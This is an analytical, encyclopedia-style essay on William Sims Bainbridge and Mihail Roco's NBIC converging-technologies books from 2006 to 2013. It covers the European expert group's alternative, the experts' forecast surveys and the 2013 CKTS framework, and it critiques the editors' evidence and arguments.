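# William Sims Bainbridge and Mihail Roco's later books on converging technologies, 2006 to 2013

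## The NBIC programme before 2006

In science policy, convergence is the merging of separate sciences and technologies. One influential version concerns nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, known together as NBIC. Its main promoters were William Sims Bainbridge and Mihail C. Roco, officials at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's basic research. They helped run a series of conferences and edited the resulting books. The first NBIC report, in 2002, was about improving human performance. In three later collections, two dated 2006 and one dated 2013, the emphasis moved towards social benefit, global problems and governance, which here means all the ways in which governments, firms, experts and the public steer a technology. How large a change this was depends on what the programme included at the start.

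### The editors

Roco, a mechanical engineer, took his doctorate in Bucharest in 1976, taught at the University of Kentucky from 1981 to 1995 and wrote books on how particles move in fluids. At the NSF he became senior adviser for nanotechnology. He also chaired the interagency subcommittee in charge of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal programme for research at the scale of molecules. Roco's (2004) timeline of the initiative starts with an NSF programme on nanoparticles in March 1991. A "bottom-up" group of officials formed in November 1996, a formal interagency working group followed in September 1998, and the president announced the initiative in January 2000. So when Roco began working with Bainbridge, he had nine years' experience of winning federal funding for a new field of research.

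Bainbridge is a sociologist with a Harvard doctorate. His first book, *The Spaceflight Revolution* (1976), examined the push for space exploration, and he made his name in the sociology of religion, partly through a long field study of a cult. He therefore knew a good deal about how people gather around a vision. He directed the NSF's sociology programme from 1992 to 1999 and then held other posts there. He is a participant in the field as well as an observer of it, and has worked on "personality capture", the attempt to save a person's personality in a computer using very large questionnaires.

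### Why the four fields should merge

In *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations*, the first of the two 2006 volumes (its title page is dated 2005), Bainbridge and Roco (2005) base their case for converging technologies on what is found at the nanoscale, which runs from 1 to 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. Complex molecules form at this scale. DNA is about 3 nanometres wide by their figure, though 2 is more usual. Some transistors on computer chips were only 50 nanometres wide when they wrote. In the nervous system, the vesicles that store a nerve cell's chemical signals are in this range, and so is the gap those signals cross to reach the next cell.

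The case for convergence depends on shared tools, since working at the same scale would not be enough to unite the sciences. Nanotechnology and biotechnology both handle complex molecules, so a method from one will often work in the other. Biologists, for example, make images with quantum dots, which are specks of material a few nanometres across, and load drugs onto nanoparticles that carry them to their target. Information technology and these fields also depend on each other, because chip makers need nanoscale manufacturing to keep shrinking their components, while nanoscale and biological research need the sensors and computing power that better chips supply. Roco (2003) had already made the point in general terms in *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology*, writing that control over the basic building blocks of matter leads to "increased coherence in knowledge, technology, and education".

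The nanoscale argument is plausible for three of the four fields, and in part it describes work then under way. It is harder to apply to cognitive science, which itself combines psychology, linguistics, cultural anthropology, neuroscience and some of artificial intelligence. Bainbridge and Roco concede that cognitive science is the least mature of the four and that its links to nanoscience are only "visible on the horizon", but they see its immaturity as promise. However, their argument doesn't explain how to get from nanoscale facts, such as the width of the gap between two neurons, to an account of how a person comes to hold a belief.

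### The conference series

The NBIC programme grew out of interest in the social implications of nanotechnology. The NSF held a workshop on the subject in September 2000, and Roco and Bainbridge edited the resulting book, published in 2001. The National Nanotechnology Initiative held a second workshop in December 2003 to update the findings.

In December 2001, the NSF and the US Department of Commerce organised the meeting that launched NBIC. It led to Roco and Bainbridge's *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a June 2002 report that Kluwer published as a book in 2003. Three more NBIC conferences followed, in Los Angeles in 2003, New York in 2004 and near Kona, Hawaii, in 2005. The Los Angeles conference resulted in *The Coevolution of Human Potential and Converging Technologies* (2004), which Roco edited with the bioengineer Carlo Montemagno.

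The Los Angeles and New York meetings both kept "improving human performance" in their titles, but they also covered ethics. The 2004 volume included a paper by the philosopher George Khushf on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of technology to raise physical or mental abilities above normal rather than to treat illness. He spoke on the subject again in New York.

According to Bainbridge and Roco, the question at the first conference was whether visionary work on NBIC would have any impact, and at the later ones it was "how and when?" The change was a confident one, since four years is a short time to find out whether a vision has had an effect.

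In *Societal implications of nanoscience and nanotechnology*, Roco and Bainbridge (2005) reported the judgments of experts from industry, universities and government at a meeting under the nanotechnology initiative. Technological convergence was one of several themes, which also included governance, ethics and law, public perceptions and education. Some of what looks new in the later NBIC books had therefore already appeared in their nanotechnology series before 2006.

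### The promises of the first report

The 2001 workshop covered subjects including human cognition and communication, health, and national security, as the technology news site CNET reported in 2002. In the 2003 edition, Roco and Bainbridge gave 82 pages to the chapter on cognition and communication and 95 to the one on health and physical capabilities, a total of 177 pages mainly about the minds and bodies of individuals.

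In *Converging Technologies*, a report for the European Commission, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2004) reprinted three passages to start discussion among his readers. In one, from their overview, Roco and Bainbridge predicted that fast interfaces between brains and machines would transform factory work, control cars, ensure military superiority and make new sports and art forms possible. In another, a contributor imagined a "GULP sense", short for Giant UpLoad Process, that would let a person absorb a whole book at once and immediately reason from its contents. The contributor admitted that work on creating new sense organs had barely begun, but cited cochlear and retinal implants as encouraging signs. The success of cochlear implants is thin evidence for a GULP sense, because they partly restore a sense that most people have rather than create a new one.

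CNET also reported in 2002 that some critics did not believe such promises could come true, and that others worried about the harm that very capable robots or genetically modified organisms might do.

The first report also addressed society. It had a chapter on group and societal outcomes, with Bainbridge among the contributors. In a short paper, Michael Gorman, who studies how scientists work together, proposed a model for combining social science with nanotechnology. One contributor hoped that within half a century intelligent machines would create the wealth to feed, house, educate and care for the whole world. In their recommendations, the editors linked the programme to population growth, pressure on resources and the danger of social conflict, and called its success "essential to the future of humanity". They also wanted scientists, social scientists and civic organisations to address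 the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) from the beginning.

The editors forecast that genetic control of humans, animals and crops would greatly benefit human welfare and that a broad consensus on the moral issues "will be built in the process". In the third passage that Nordmann reprinted, they supposed that "wholly new ethical principles" might come to govern brain implants, robots and the boundary of death. They thus expected ethics to adapt to technology. Similarly, they expected social benefits to follow from better performance by people and machines. The 2002 report therefore had social aims but pursued most of them through individual performance, and any change in the later books has to be judged against that approach.

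### The European answer

The European Commission took notice of the programme in June 2003 and set up an expert group that December. Its 25 members came from philosophy, physics, economics, law, neurobiology and other fields, and Kristine Bruland, a historian at the University of Oslo, chaired the group. It met four times between February and June 2004, after which Nordmann, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, wrote its report. The report presented the group's own views and did not bind the Commission.

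Part of the disagreement was in the group's instructions, in which the Commission's foresight unit asked for research on models of cooperation to break with the idea that individual performance is the only measure of success. The unit also noted that critics had repeatedly faulted the American report for its very wide range of assumptions about technology.

The group's best-known distinction is between engineering *of* the mind and engineering *for* the mind. The first changes the brain itself, for instance with an implant that adds a capacity, while the second changes what surrounds the brain, such as the tools people use to find information and make decisions. The group wanted Europe to pursue the second, partly for moral reasons, and made the same distinction for the body. It argued that if some people buy an advantage for themselves or their children, others may feel forced to do the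 same, and that a person who comes to see human beings as machines to be perfected may lose ideas such as freedom and moral choice.

Other reasons were scientific. According to Nordmann, some NBIC visions underestimate how complex cognition is. Engineers who build from molecules upwards assume that a problem can be solved at its physical basis, but meaning, emotional response and patterns of social life arguably come from socialisation. The group left the question open and proposed a conference to examine the American report's assumptions about cognitive science.

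Nordmann also challenged the assumption, which enthusiasts and critics alike tended to make, that everyone would want or need brain implants if they worked. In his science-fiction scenario, implants that give access to stores of expert knowledge go on sale. They never work in 5 per cent of buyers, and another 5 per cent lose access within three months. Half of the rest must stop what they are doing and concentrate before they can use the implant, and a few users suffer brain damage or go mad. By then a voice-operated wristband with all the same services has been on sale for years, and the implants fail commercially. The figures are invented and are not evidence about real implants, but his argument does not depend on them. An enhancement has to beat the best device outside the body as well as the unaided brain.

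The group recommended a strict separation between military ambitions for converging technologies and their development in Europe. It warned of autonomous weapons, the manipulation of soldiers' bodies and minds, and a new arms race, but allowed for security research, such as better detection of biological weapons.

The group's alternative kept the form of the American programme but removed its goal of improving human performance. The group noticed that the title of the 2002 report followed a pattern, "converging technologies for" some purpose and then a list of fields, and that others had begun to fill in the pattern differently. A Canadian foresight study had replaced human performance with health, ecosystems and food, and a Norwegian researcher had suggested waters fit for salmon. Nordmann therefore defined converging technologies as technologies and bodies of knowledge "that enable each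 other in the pursuit of a common goal". This definition left the goal open, which made choosing it a political question. The group named its approach Converging Technologies for the European Knowledge Society, or CTEKS. It did not set a permanent goal but suggested several programmes, including natural language processing for a continent of many languages, the treatment of obesity, and buildings that generate energy and recycle their waste. The social sciences and humanities were to join as full partners.

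The group's 16 recommendations included a permanent observatory to follow research as it happened, social research alongside the laboratory work, and a process for setting a design's ethical and social requirements before engineers began work on it. The group also wanted funders to compare every proposal with low-tech or no-tech answers, such as a new law or a change of habits. This may be the most practical idea in Nordmann's report, and the American passages he reprinted contain no comparable test.

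The alternative had weaknesses too, because its line between *of* and *for* is less firm than it sounds. Nordmann himself observed that video games can alter how people think, and that both approaches make the mind a target of design and may lead people to surrender freedom to machines. One of his examples of European research was a project at Lund University to build an artificial hand controlled by the patient's brain, possibly through implanted microchips. This project differs from the American plans in treating a disability, which is a separate distinction from the one between *of* and *for*.

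The European group was as sure as the Americans that convergence would shape daily life, and it thought that locally generated renewable energy might cover nearly all energy needs within a century. It also admitted that no CTEKS research community existed yet, so public funding would have to come before anyone could measure results. In 2004 both the Europeans and the Americans had little more than a plan. They disagreed mainly about who should choose the goal, and at what stage.

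In the opening chapter of their next NBIC book, Bainbridge and Roco listed the European report among publications that had made progress in understanding the field's social implications, rather than treating it as an attack.

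## The two volumes of 2006

*Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* grew out of the New York conference of 2004 and has 19 chapters and three appendices. Its published subtitle is "Converging Technologies in Society", but the heading on its pages is "Converging Technologies for Human Progress". The title no longer refers to human performance, but the book still covers it in chapters on memory drugs, neurotechnology, and the ethics and politics of human enhancement.

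### The editors' argument

After declaring that only "how and when?" remained to be asked, Bainbridge and Roco called convergence "progressive" in two senses. They meant that the fields are merging step by step, apparently at an accelerating rate, and that the merger will bring human progress if people apply it creatively to great needs. Using one word for both makes it easy to treat checkable evidence of merging as evidence of benefit, even though the benefit depends on what people do with the merger.

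The editors also found it hard to see how humanity could avoid conflicts like those of the 20th century without both technical and social convergence. They attributed those conflicts to limited resources and social differences. They reasoned that existing technology could not make the whole world prosperous without using up essential resources, so the world needed more advanced technology, and convergence was the way to achieve it.

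The starting point is reasonable, because better technology can get more out of the same materials. However, a single field can also make such advances. Cheaper solar cells and hardier crops, for example, do not require a merger with cognitive science. Greater efficiency can also make a product cheaper, so people use more of it. Many of the last century's wars arose partly from nationalism and ideology, which abundance would not have removed. A technology that reaches rich countries first can also widen social differences. The editors gave no historical case or estimate to support their claim.

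A survey by Bainbridge at the back of the book makes the argument even more awkward. The experts he asked expected convergence to greatly strengthen national security by 2020, but not to greatly improve group and societal outcomes until 2050.

### Were the fields merging?

Evan Michelson's chapter in Bainbridge and Roco's volume comes closest to checking the factual claim. He proposed five measures of convergence and gathered figures for each:

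- Government spending: President Bush asked for $849 million for nanotechnology research in the 2004 budget, about 10 per cent more than Congress had granted for 2003. The request for 2005 was near $1 billion, double the level of 2001. In September 2004 the National Cancer Institute also committed $144.3 million over five years to using nanotechnology against cancer.
- University programmes: Cornell founded a Nanobiotechnology Center in 2000, with more than 40 faculty members from Cornell and elsewhere. More than half of US states had a university with some kind of department of bioinformatics, the use of computing to analyse biological data.
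- Alliances between firms: The consultancy Lux Research found that 30 per cent of the companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US firms, had announced nanotechnology partnerships. It expected such alliances to grow about fivefold in three to five years.
- Expansion within firms: 63 per cent of the same companies, or 19 of the 30, were paying for nanotechnology research. Michelson's examples of firms entering new fields include Hewlett-Packard, which was growing nanoscale wires, and Nestlé, which was studying tiny particles in food.
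- Patent citations: Of 6,400 nanotechnology patents identified at the US patent office in 2002, roughly 1,200 concerned molecular biology and microbiology and 800 concerned drugs and similar treatments. Together they made up about 31 per cent.

These figures are good evidence that money and interest were flowing into nanotechnology, but weaker evidence that fields were merging. The federal nanotechnology budget could have doubled without its recipients ever working with biologists. The patent figures are more useful because they show where fields overlap, but they come from a single year. Michelson called for a fuller analysis of patents, and the patent office had only recently created a category for nanotechnology.

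Nearly all of Michelson's examples join two fields, usually nanotechnology or information technology with biology. He acknowledged that cognitive science had received less attention and asked for case studies of it. This is a problem for the editors because most of what he measured could be the "mundane growth" of interdisciplinary fields such as biochemistry, which they had warned readers not to mistake for the great convergence.

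In a second appendix, Bainbridge described 96 information technology projects funded by the NSF, eight in each of 12 categories, that he thought had promoted convergence. He admitted that a typical project joined only small, neighbouring parts of two fields, but he predicted that full convergence would achieve far more.

CONTECS, a European research project on converging technologies, found more bluntly that convergence was partly a policy buzzword. If an agency uses the word in its calls for proposals, researchers will use it to describe their work and universities will name centres after it. Some of the growth in programmes and spending may therefore reflect the idea's popularity with funders.

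The difficulty remains in *Convergence Research*, where Roco (2024) wrote that the outcomes of converging technologies and improving human capabilities "are prevalent". Products that combine several fields are common, but chip makers and drug companies had good reasons to combine fields without any NBIC programme.

### Roco's ten policy challenges

In his chapter in the first volume, Roco took the merger as given and discussed how to manage it. He dated convergence at the nanoscale to about 2000 and expected engineers to be building whole systems with NBIC methods by about 2020. He was mainly concerned about "a possible instability in human development", because the new tools disturb living things at the level of their basic building blocks and people may find the disturbance hard to control afterwards. He gave no specific example, but a genetic change that passes to later generations would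 fit his description.

Roco then set out ten policy challenges, about half of which concern building up the field. Companies would need laboratories with expertise in all four areas, and a coordinating group from universities, industry, government and civil organisations would plan for the long term. He wanted shared technology platforms, like those General Electric and Sandia National Laboratories were already developing, and closer partnerships between universities, industry and government. He also wanted new criteria for success that included training, infrastructure and quality of life.

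His most concrete proposal was to teach first- and second-year undergraduates unifying concepts of matter, information and biological systems before they specialised. He wrote that students were beginning to see the broader connections between fields only in the last years of a doctorate.

The remaining challenges concern how to guide the development of technology. Roco called for respect for human dignity and physical integrity, attention to health and environmental risks, and international cooperation. He wanted courts and the patent system to prepare for discoveries, such as those about the brain, instead of relying on precedent. He also wanted to shorten the usual delay between a new technology and society's response to it.

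Roco's recommendations do not fit well with his worry that harm may be hard to control after the fact. That worry is a reason to spend longer on a technology before releasing it, yet he also wanted to minimise the delay between research and commercialisation. He recommended an approach that was both "anticipatory" and "corrective", but his second reason casts doubt on whether correction would work. He also gave no condition under which an agency should stop a project.

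Roco also argued for funding. He wrote that the NBIC programme was first conceived as a successor to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which reached about $1.2 billion in the 2005 fiscal year, or to the federal information technology research initiative, which he put at about $2 billion. By contrast, the NSF's priority area on human and social dynamics, begun in 2003, received just over $20 million a year. Roco presented NBIC as a way to correct this imbalance, and one of his ten challenges is to create a successor programme centred on people's biomedical and cognitive needs.

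### A personal adviser and a preserved life

Bainbridge's chapter 14 is about cognitive technologies, his term for science-based ways of adding to human knowledge, thought and creativity. He gives two main examples, both continuing his earlier work on personality capture.

The first is ANNE, short for Analogies in Natural Emotion, a program he had built for a tablet computer. A user who is nervous about a speech, for example, types a short description, such as "lecturing to a critical audience", and rates the situation on 23 scales from 1 to 8. Twenty of the scales are for emotions such as fear, pride and boredom, and the other three record how good, active and strong the situation seems. ANNE then lists the situations in its database that the user feels most similarly about.

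The database held 2,000 situations. Bainbridge took half of them from online questionnaires that asked hundreds of people what might cause a given emotion, and half from web searches. One person rated every situation on two scales, and later on the 23 scales over several months, for a total of 50,000 ratings. For this person, lecturing to a critical audience resembled going to the dentist, being locked out of a car, riding a roller coaster and being screamed at, and Bainbridge saw helplessness as the common theme. The program leaves the decision to the user, who is supposed to learn from the comparison or remember what worked before.

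He also used the ratings to map how this person's emotions related to one another. Factor analysis, which finds groups of variables that rise and fall together, produced one group of unpleasant emotions, one of pleasant emotions and one that ran from boredom and indifference to excitement and surprise. Psychologists more often ask many people a few questions, and Bainbridge argued that this can hide important differences between individuals. His point about method is fair, but ANNE contained one person's answers, and he reported no test of whether its comparisons helped anyone make a better decision.

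His second example is the preservation of a whole life in digital form. As a pilot, he gathered the records of his grandfather, William Seaman Bainbridge, a well-known surgeon who died in 1947. They included scientific papers, diaries, photographs of the family's New York apartment and a 1932 home film showing him carving a watermelon for the Polish Olympic team. The grandson linked objects that appear in more than one photograph, as a first step towards rebuilding the rooms in virtual reality. He cited related work, such as a Microsoft project in which the computer pioneer Gordon Bell had scanned his own papers, photographs and recordings. He predicted that a psychotherapist would one day be able to join a client at a family dinner from the client's childhood.

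Bainbridge saw two problems in this, which were how to organise the records and how to infer a person's mind from them. The first was close to being solved even then, but the second is much harder, because people choose what to keep and often perform for the camera. A recording of a dinner would also capture everyone else at the table. Bainbridge noted that cognitive technologies would call privacy norms into question, but he did not work out whose consent such an archive would need.

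Bainbridge also meant these inventions to draw people away from religion. He and Rodney Stark, a fellow sociologist, had theorized that people accept supernatural promises because the natural world cannot supply some of what they want most, such as eternal life. Bainbridge expected converging sciences to leave "little room for faith", but thought people would give up religion only if science offered them valuable rewards and became personal, celebrating the individual. By his own theory, though, an emotional adviser and a digital memorial are poor substitutes for eternal life, so religion should survive them.

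### The survey of applications

For the book's first appendix, Bainbridge listed 76 predicted applications of convergence from the NBIC reports and consulted 26 of the reports' contributors. They estimated when each application might be achieved and rated its benefit from 0 to 10. Bainbridge reported the mean rating and the median date, using the median so that extreme answers such as "never" would not distort the result.

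| Predicted application | Median date | Mean benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Instant access to needed information anywhere in the world | 2015 | 8.3 |
| Changes to soldiers' biochemistry for greater endurance | 2015 | 5.5 |
| A portable AI adviser that understands the user's emotions | 2025 | 7.0 |
| The technical means to ensure enough food, clean air and clean water | 2030 | 9.2 |
| Fast interfaces between brains and machines | 2030 | 6.4 |
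| Affordable sequencing of each person's genetic code | 2035 | 6.6 |
| Technologies that largely overcome blindness, deafness and immobility | 2035 | 8.8 |
| Control of weapons and vehicles by thought | 2045 | 4.5 |
| A predictive science of how societies behave | 2050 | 6.7 |
| The knowledge and computing power to build a machine equivalent to the human brain | 2085 | 5.6 |

The contributors rated food, air and water highest of all 76 items and thought-controlled weapons lowest. They rated aids for disabled people above devices that would connect to the nervous system to enhance performance, which scored 6.8. They also favoured some forms of enhancement, giving 8.5 to a more durable, healthier and more energetic body. Still, people close to the programme already valued basic needs and the relief of disability above some of its most famous promises, so the later emphasis on social benefit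 had support among its own contributors.

The predicted dates had mixed success. Smartphones and search engines made the first prediction roughly right for people with a good connection. Genome sequencing arrived much sooner than 2035 and cost about $1,000 per person by the mid-2010s, but the full understanding of genetic variation in human performance predicted in the same item has not followed. The AI adviser arrived on time, as many people were asking chatbots on their phones about their feelings by 2025. These chatbots predict text and do not need ANNE's 2,000 rated situations. Progress in AI has also made 2085 look late for a machine equivalent to the brain.

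Neither the hits nor the misses deserve much weight. All 26 respondents had contributed to the NBIC reports, and Bainbridge acknowledged that their ratings mixed expertise with personal values. Many items also combine several claims, so some parts can come true without the others.

Other contributors to the book focused more on who would steer the technologies than on dates. George Khushf argued that ethical reflection has to be part of research from the start, because NBIC would soon produce new problems faster than ethicists could deal with them afterwards. James Hughes, who taught at Trinity College, expected human enhancement to divide politics between technoconservatives and technoprogressives, with people from both left and right on each side. Bruce Tonn of the University of Tennessee imagined self-sufficient households and governments without territory, and warned that much existing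 social science might become obsolete.

### *Progress in Convergence*

The second volume, Bainbridge and Roco's *Progress in Convergence: Technologies for Human Wellbeing*, appeared in December 2006 as volume 1093 of the *Annals of the New York Academy of Sciences*. The editors traced its background to the NSF's first conference on the societal implications of nanotechnology in 2000. They gave three reasons for a new book: people now understood convergence well enough to consider its governance and human consequences seriously, several research projects had begun to deliver results, and NBIC researchers had become a real community. Their list of promising areas still included physical and mental performance, along with education and work efficiency.

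According to the abstract of Bainbridge and Roco's introduction, *Reality of Rapid Convergence* (2006), the book has 18 chapters in five parts. Four chapters give an overview, four cover the meeting of nanotechnology and biology, two cover information infrastructure, four cover cognitive technologies, and four cover social and ethical implications. The editors had also described the last four of the earlier volume's 19 chapters as covering social, legal and ethical implications. By their own grouping, the number of such chapters stayed the same under the new subtitle, and their share of the book hardly changed.

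The opening chapter, Roco's *Progress in governance of converging technologies integrated from the nanoscale* (2006), reflects the greater emphasis on governance. In its abstract, Roco argued that governance should support both the transformative effects of the technologies and their responsible development. He identified four levels at which governance can work: adapting existing regulations and organisations, creating new ones for converging technologies, making national policies and building up institutions, and reaching international agreements. For example, existing rules on toxic chemicals might cover a new nanoparticle, while a technology that many countries develop at once may call for a treaty.

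This improves on the ten challenges, which are mostly a list of things to be done, because it sorts the possible responses by who would have to act. Roco's principles of good governance are more demanding and include transparency and the participation of everyone involved in or affected by the new technologies. He expected convergence to reshape social relationships in general, so nearly everyone would have to be included, and someone would have to decide who represents whom.

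Bainbridge also wrote a chapter alone, *Transformative Concepts in Scientific Convergence* (2006). As its title indicates, it approaches unity through ideas rather than through the shared nanoscale tools on which he and Roco had based their case.

### The debate of 2007

In 2007 the *Journal of Medicine and Philosophy* published a debate on the ethics of convergence. Nordmann, who had written the European group's report, contrasted the American and European approaches and argued for what he called productive disillusionment. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy objected to reducing ethics to managing risks or weighing costs and benefits. Regulators can measure a particle's toxicity, but that kind of measurement cannot settle what human dignity requires. Dupuy's objection applies to much of the NBIC literature on governance, including Roco's.

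Bainbridge's contribution, *Converging technologies and human destiny*, went far beyond anything he had published with Roco. He argued that falling birth rates, secularisation and the disintegration of the family were signs that Western civilisation was beginning to collapse, and so he thought it pointless to be cautious about converging technologies. He looked to the unification of science for a new basis for ethics, and suggested that the next civilisation should become interstellar.

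Birth rates had fallen in most rich countries, but they fell as people grew richer and lived longer, so the decline is weak evidence of collapse. Even if Bainbridge were right about the danger, caution could still be useful, because a society in trouble is less able to recover from a serious mistake. His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Roco's policy, which depends on having enough time to anticipate harm and correct it.

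## The 2013 volume's account of how convergence works

In *Convergence of Knowledge, Technology and Society*, Roco, Bainbridge and colleagues (2013) proposed a general theory, missing from the earlier books, of how fields merge and how governments could speed up the process. They extended convergence beyond science and technology to communities and areas of human activity, and named the new stage CKTS, for convergence of knowledge and technology for the benefit of society.

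### The study

Roco and Bainbridge coordinated the study. Their two co-editors led its expert panel, with George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist, as chair and Bruce Tonn, who had written for the first 2006 volume, as co-chair. The World Technology Evaluation Center, a non-profit institute that assesses international research for US agencies, managed the work, and its president called Roco "the guiding light for the whole effort". Bainbridge and Roco were corresponding editors of the chapter on the human scale. Bainbridge also compiled a bibliography and was the contact for an appendix on the old NBIC forecasts.

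Six federal bodies sponsored the study: the NSF, the National Institutes of Health, NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Defense and the Department of Agriculture. The Wilson Center's *Leading Scientists Discuss Converging Technologies*, a set of interviews produced with the NSF, gives the study's title as "Societal Convergence for Human Progress". As in 2006, the title left out "performance", but the panel still hoped to raise people's physical and cognitive abilities. Its three goals were economic productivity, human potential and a sustainable quality of life for all.

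The organisers held workshops in São Paulo in November 2011 (40 participants); Arlington, Virginia, in June 2012 (85); Leuven, Belgium, in September 2012 (50); and Seoul (105) and Beijing (41) in October 2012. They presented the findings in Arlington in December 2012.

Some guests were sceptical. In São Paulo, the Dutch speaker Maurits Doorn argued that hype and counter-hype had distracted people from what was happening in the field. None of the Latin American participants could name a research group in their own country that was set up to work in all four NBIC areas. In Leuven, Nordmann and his colleagues restated his 2004 definition of converging technologies.

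### The old forecasts reviewed

Appendix D revisits 20 goals from the first NBIC report. Bainbridge's survey, published in his and Roco's 2006 volume, had given each goal a median date, so the appendix could compare forecasts with results.

| Median date | Number of goals | Examples | Verdict in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 | Instant access to information; wearable health sensors | Technology in place, with questions mainly about how people use it |
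| 2020 | 8 | Faster learning; smart sensors on farms | Partly achieved, "by no means completely" |
| 2025 | 3 | Helpful robots and software agents; a more durable body | Not close |
| 2030 | 5 | Fast links between brains and machines; control of genetics | None given |
| 2050 | 1 | Profitable use of resources in space | None given |

The evidence is thin. For the 2015 goals, the appendix cites search engines, organisations that work online and the large share of people carrying smartphones. But it also reports that many uses of wearable sensors had lagged, probably because of cost. For the eight goals due in 2020, it gives one general assessment and no figures.

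Chapter 4, by Roco and others, is more positive. Its summary of the Seoul workshop says that all 20 goals "have seen significant progress" and cites Appendix D, but that appendix contains no assessment of six of the goals and describes three as not close to achievement.

The appendix also reviews 20 later goals. Survey respondents had expected affordable genome sequencing and wide use of three-dimensional printers in the second half of the 2030s, but by 2013 both looked achievable much sooner. The appendix describes software agents as "not close" in 2013, but many people were using them by 2025, the survey's median date, although household robots remained rare. These cases suggest that the survey forecasts were too cautious about technologies whose costs were falling fast, and that a review two years before the first deadline could not settle much.

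Several of the 2020 goals assumed that people would understand their own lives better and cooperate more easily. The appendix contrasts this optimism with the public discontent that followed the financial crisis, and suggests turning the predictions into "prescriptions", or things people need to achieve. This makes political sense, but it keeps the predictions from failing as forecasts by turning them into goals.

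The appendix ends with 20 open questions and 20 possible trade-offs. One trade-off is that direct stimulation of the brain may counter many diseases but raises the question of who may control another person's mind. Another is that constant health monitoring may improve people's lives but reduce their privacy. The 2002 report predicted that consensus on the ethics of genetic control would form along the way. The 2013 appendix treats such conflicts as matters for research and debate.

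### Three stages of convergence

The panel defined convergence as a growing interaction among separate disciplines, technologies, communities and areas of activity. The interaction makes them compatible, combines them, creates "added value" and branches into new areas to meet shared goals. Nordmann's definition also included shared goals, but he wanted a political process to choose the goal, whereas the panel had three goals of its own.

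The definition also makes benefit part of convergence. If chemists, biologists and engineers worked together to make a deadlier nerve gas, their fields would have merged, but few people would call the result a benefit to society. Bainbridge and Roco's use of "progressive" in 2006 had also blurred the distinction between merging fields and benefiting society.

By the panel's account, convergence has come in three stages:

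- Nanotechnology, from the late 1990s, brought together chemistry, physics, biology and engineering to work on matter at the nanoscale.
- NBIC, in the 2000s, connected four technologies through their basic units, which are atoms, DNA, bits and synapses, the junctions between nerve cells.
- CKTS, from about 2010, connects those technologies with human activity in general and is meant to follow society's values and needs.

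Each stage corresponds to a report that Roco helped to edit, in 1999, 2003 and 2013. The sequence is therefore a fair history of his programme, but showing that research changed in the same order requires separate evidence.

Chapter 4 reported a search of the Web of Science, a database of scientific papers, for words beginning with "nano", "bio", "info" and "cognit". Papers containing all four had averaged only about five a year since the 2001 workshop. Work that joined two or three of the fields grew much faster, and since 2010 about 5 per cent of NSF awards had involved at least two of them. The chapter conceded that most convergence was still "coincidental" and happened in pairs, chiefly nanotechnology with biotechnology and information technology with cognitive science.

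Keyword counts are crude, because "info" matches any abstract containing "information" and a paper about nerve cells may never use the word "cognitive". Even so, five papers a year is very few for a movement with conferences on several continents. The panel announced a third stage when the second had produced very little research that combined all four fields.

### Platforms and principles

To bring society into the theory, the panel divided human activity into four convergence platforms:

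- Foundational tools are the NBIC technologies themselves.
- The human scale covers how people deal with one another, with machines and with their surroundings.
- The Earth scale covers natural systems, global communications and the world economy, where people can intervene only within limits.
- The societal scale covers organisations, collective activities and procedures, including governance.

The division is loose. In June 2012, *Converging Knowledge and Technology from Atoms, Bits and Nets* (Roco, 2012) still described three scales. The volume's second chapter, *Convergence Platforms* (MacGregor, Baba and colleagues, 2013), also used "platform" in the business sense, for something that spreads new services quickly, such as the iPhone, Android or the Starbucks franchise. A phone is a platform in this sense, but it also contains nanoscale parts, changes how people talk to each other and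 relies on a worldwide network, so it belongs to several of the panel's platforms.

A case study in the Earth-scale chapter better illustrates what the scheme adds. Phytoplankton, the tiny organisms that live by photosynthesis, are short of iron in parts of the ocean. Adding a little iron makes them bloom and take up carbon dioxide, and part of that carbon sinks when they die. According to the chapter, each atom of iron leads them to capture roughly 13,000 atoms of carbon. However, the extra iron can also favour a species that makes a nerve poison, which then moves up the food chain.

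The chapter credits an "NBIC platform assessment" with informing the debate, and counts skill in making a complex decision as the cognitive part of NBIC. This is a very loose use of the term. Weighing risks well is not the same as using cognitive science, and oceanographers were testing the idea before anyone coined the name NBIC.

Five principles accompany the platforms:

1. Nature, knowledge and society depend on one another, so planners should begin with the whole system.
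2. Knowledge and technology develop through cycles of convergence and divergence.
3. Separate fields need "higher-level languages", meaning concepts and methods that they can share.
4. Some basic research should start from a vision of future uses.
5. Governments and private bodies should coordinate their efforts to promote convergence.

The list mixes claims about the world with advice to funders. Roco revised it a few months later in *Nanotechnology and Convergence* (2014), leaving out the coordination of public and private efforts and making decision analysis a separate principle.

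The examples of higher-level languages range from shared databases to music, which Roco and his co-authors included because it helps people from different cultures understand each other. A shared database can force two laboratories to agree on what a measurement means, which music cannot do. It is hard to see what method a funder could draw from both.

Starting with the whole system is more practical. In ordinary interdisciplinary work, partners usually team up first and then look for a problem. Under the chapter's "deductive" approach, planners set a goal, work out everything that affects it and then choose partners. The authors admitted that this approach depends on how well people understand the system.

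Two contributors from the US Army Corps of Engineers, Matthew Bates and Igor Linkov, described a usable form of decision analysis. Suppose a manufacturer must choose a nanomaterial for a medical device. Engineers list the options. Managers and other interested parties choose the criteria, such as cost, health risk and environmental harm, and decide how much weight each deserves. Scientists score every option, including how unsure they are, and a calculation ranks the options. A further step identifies which uncertainty, if resolved by research, would be most likely to change the decision, so that a funder knows what to study next. This is among the most concrete methods in the chapter, although specialists had spent half a century developing decision analysis without a theory of convergence.

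### The convergence–divergence cycle

Roco first described this cycle in 2002, for large trends in science and engineering. The 2013 volume applies it to knowledge, technology and society together. Its main example is the smartphone, whose history the panel divided simply into convergence and divergence, but which fits the four phases of the model roughly as follows:

| Phase | What happens | In the smartphone's case |
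|---|---|---|
| A. Creative | People connect ideas from separate fields | Radio, data networks, new materials, nanoelectronics and research on how people use computers |
| B. Integration | The parts become a new system for known uses | One pocket device for calls, messages and the web |
| C. Innovation | The system gives rise to new skills and products | Thousands of apps, including social networks |
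| D. Outcomes | New uses spread and supply ideas for later cycles | Control of swarms of small satellites; round-the-clock medical monitoring |

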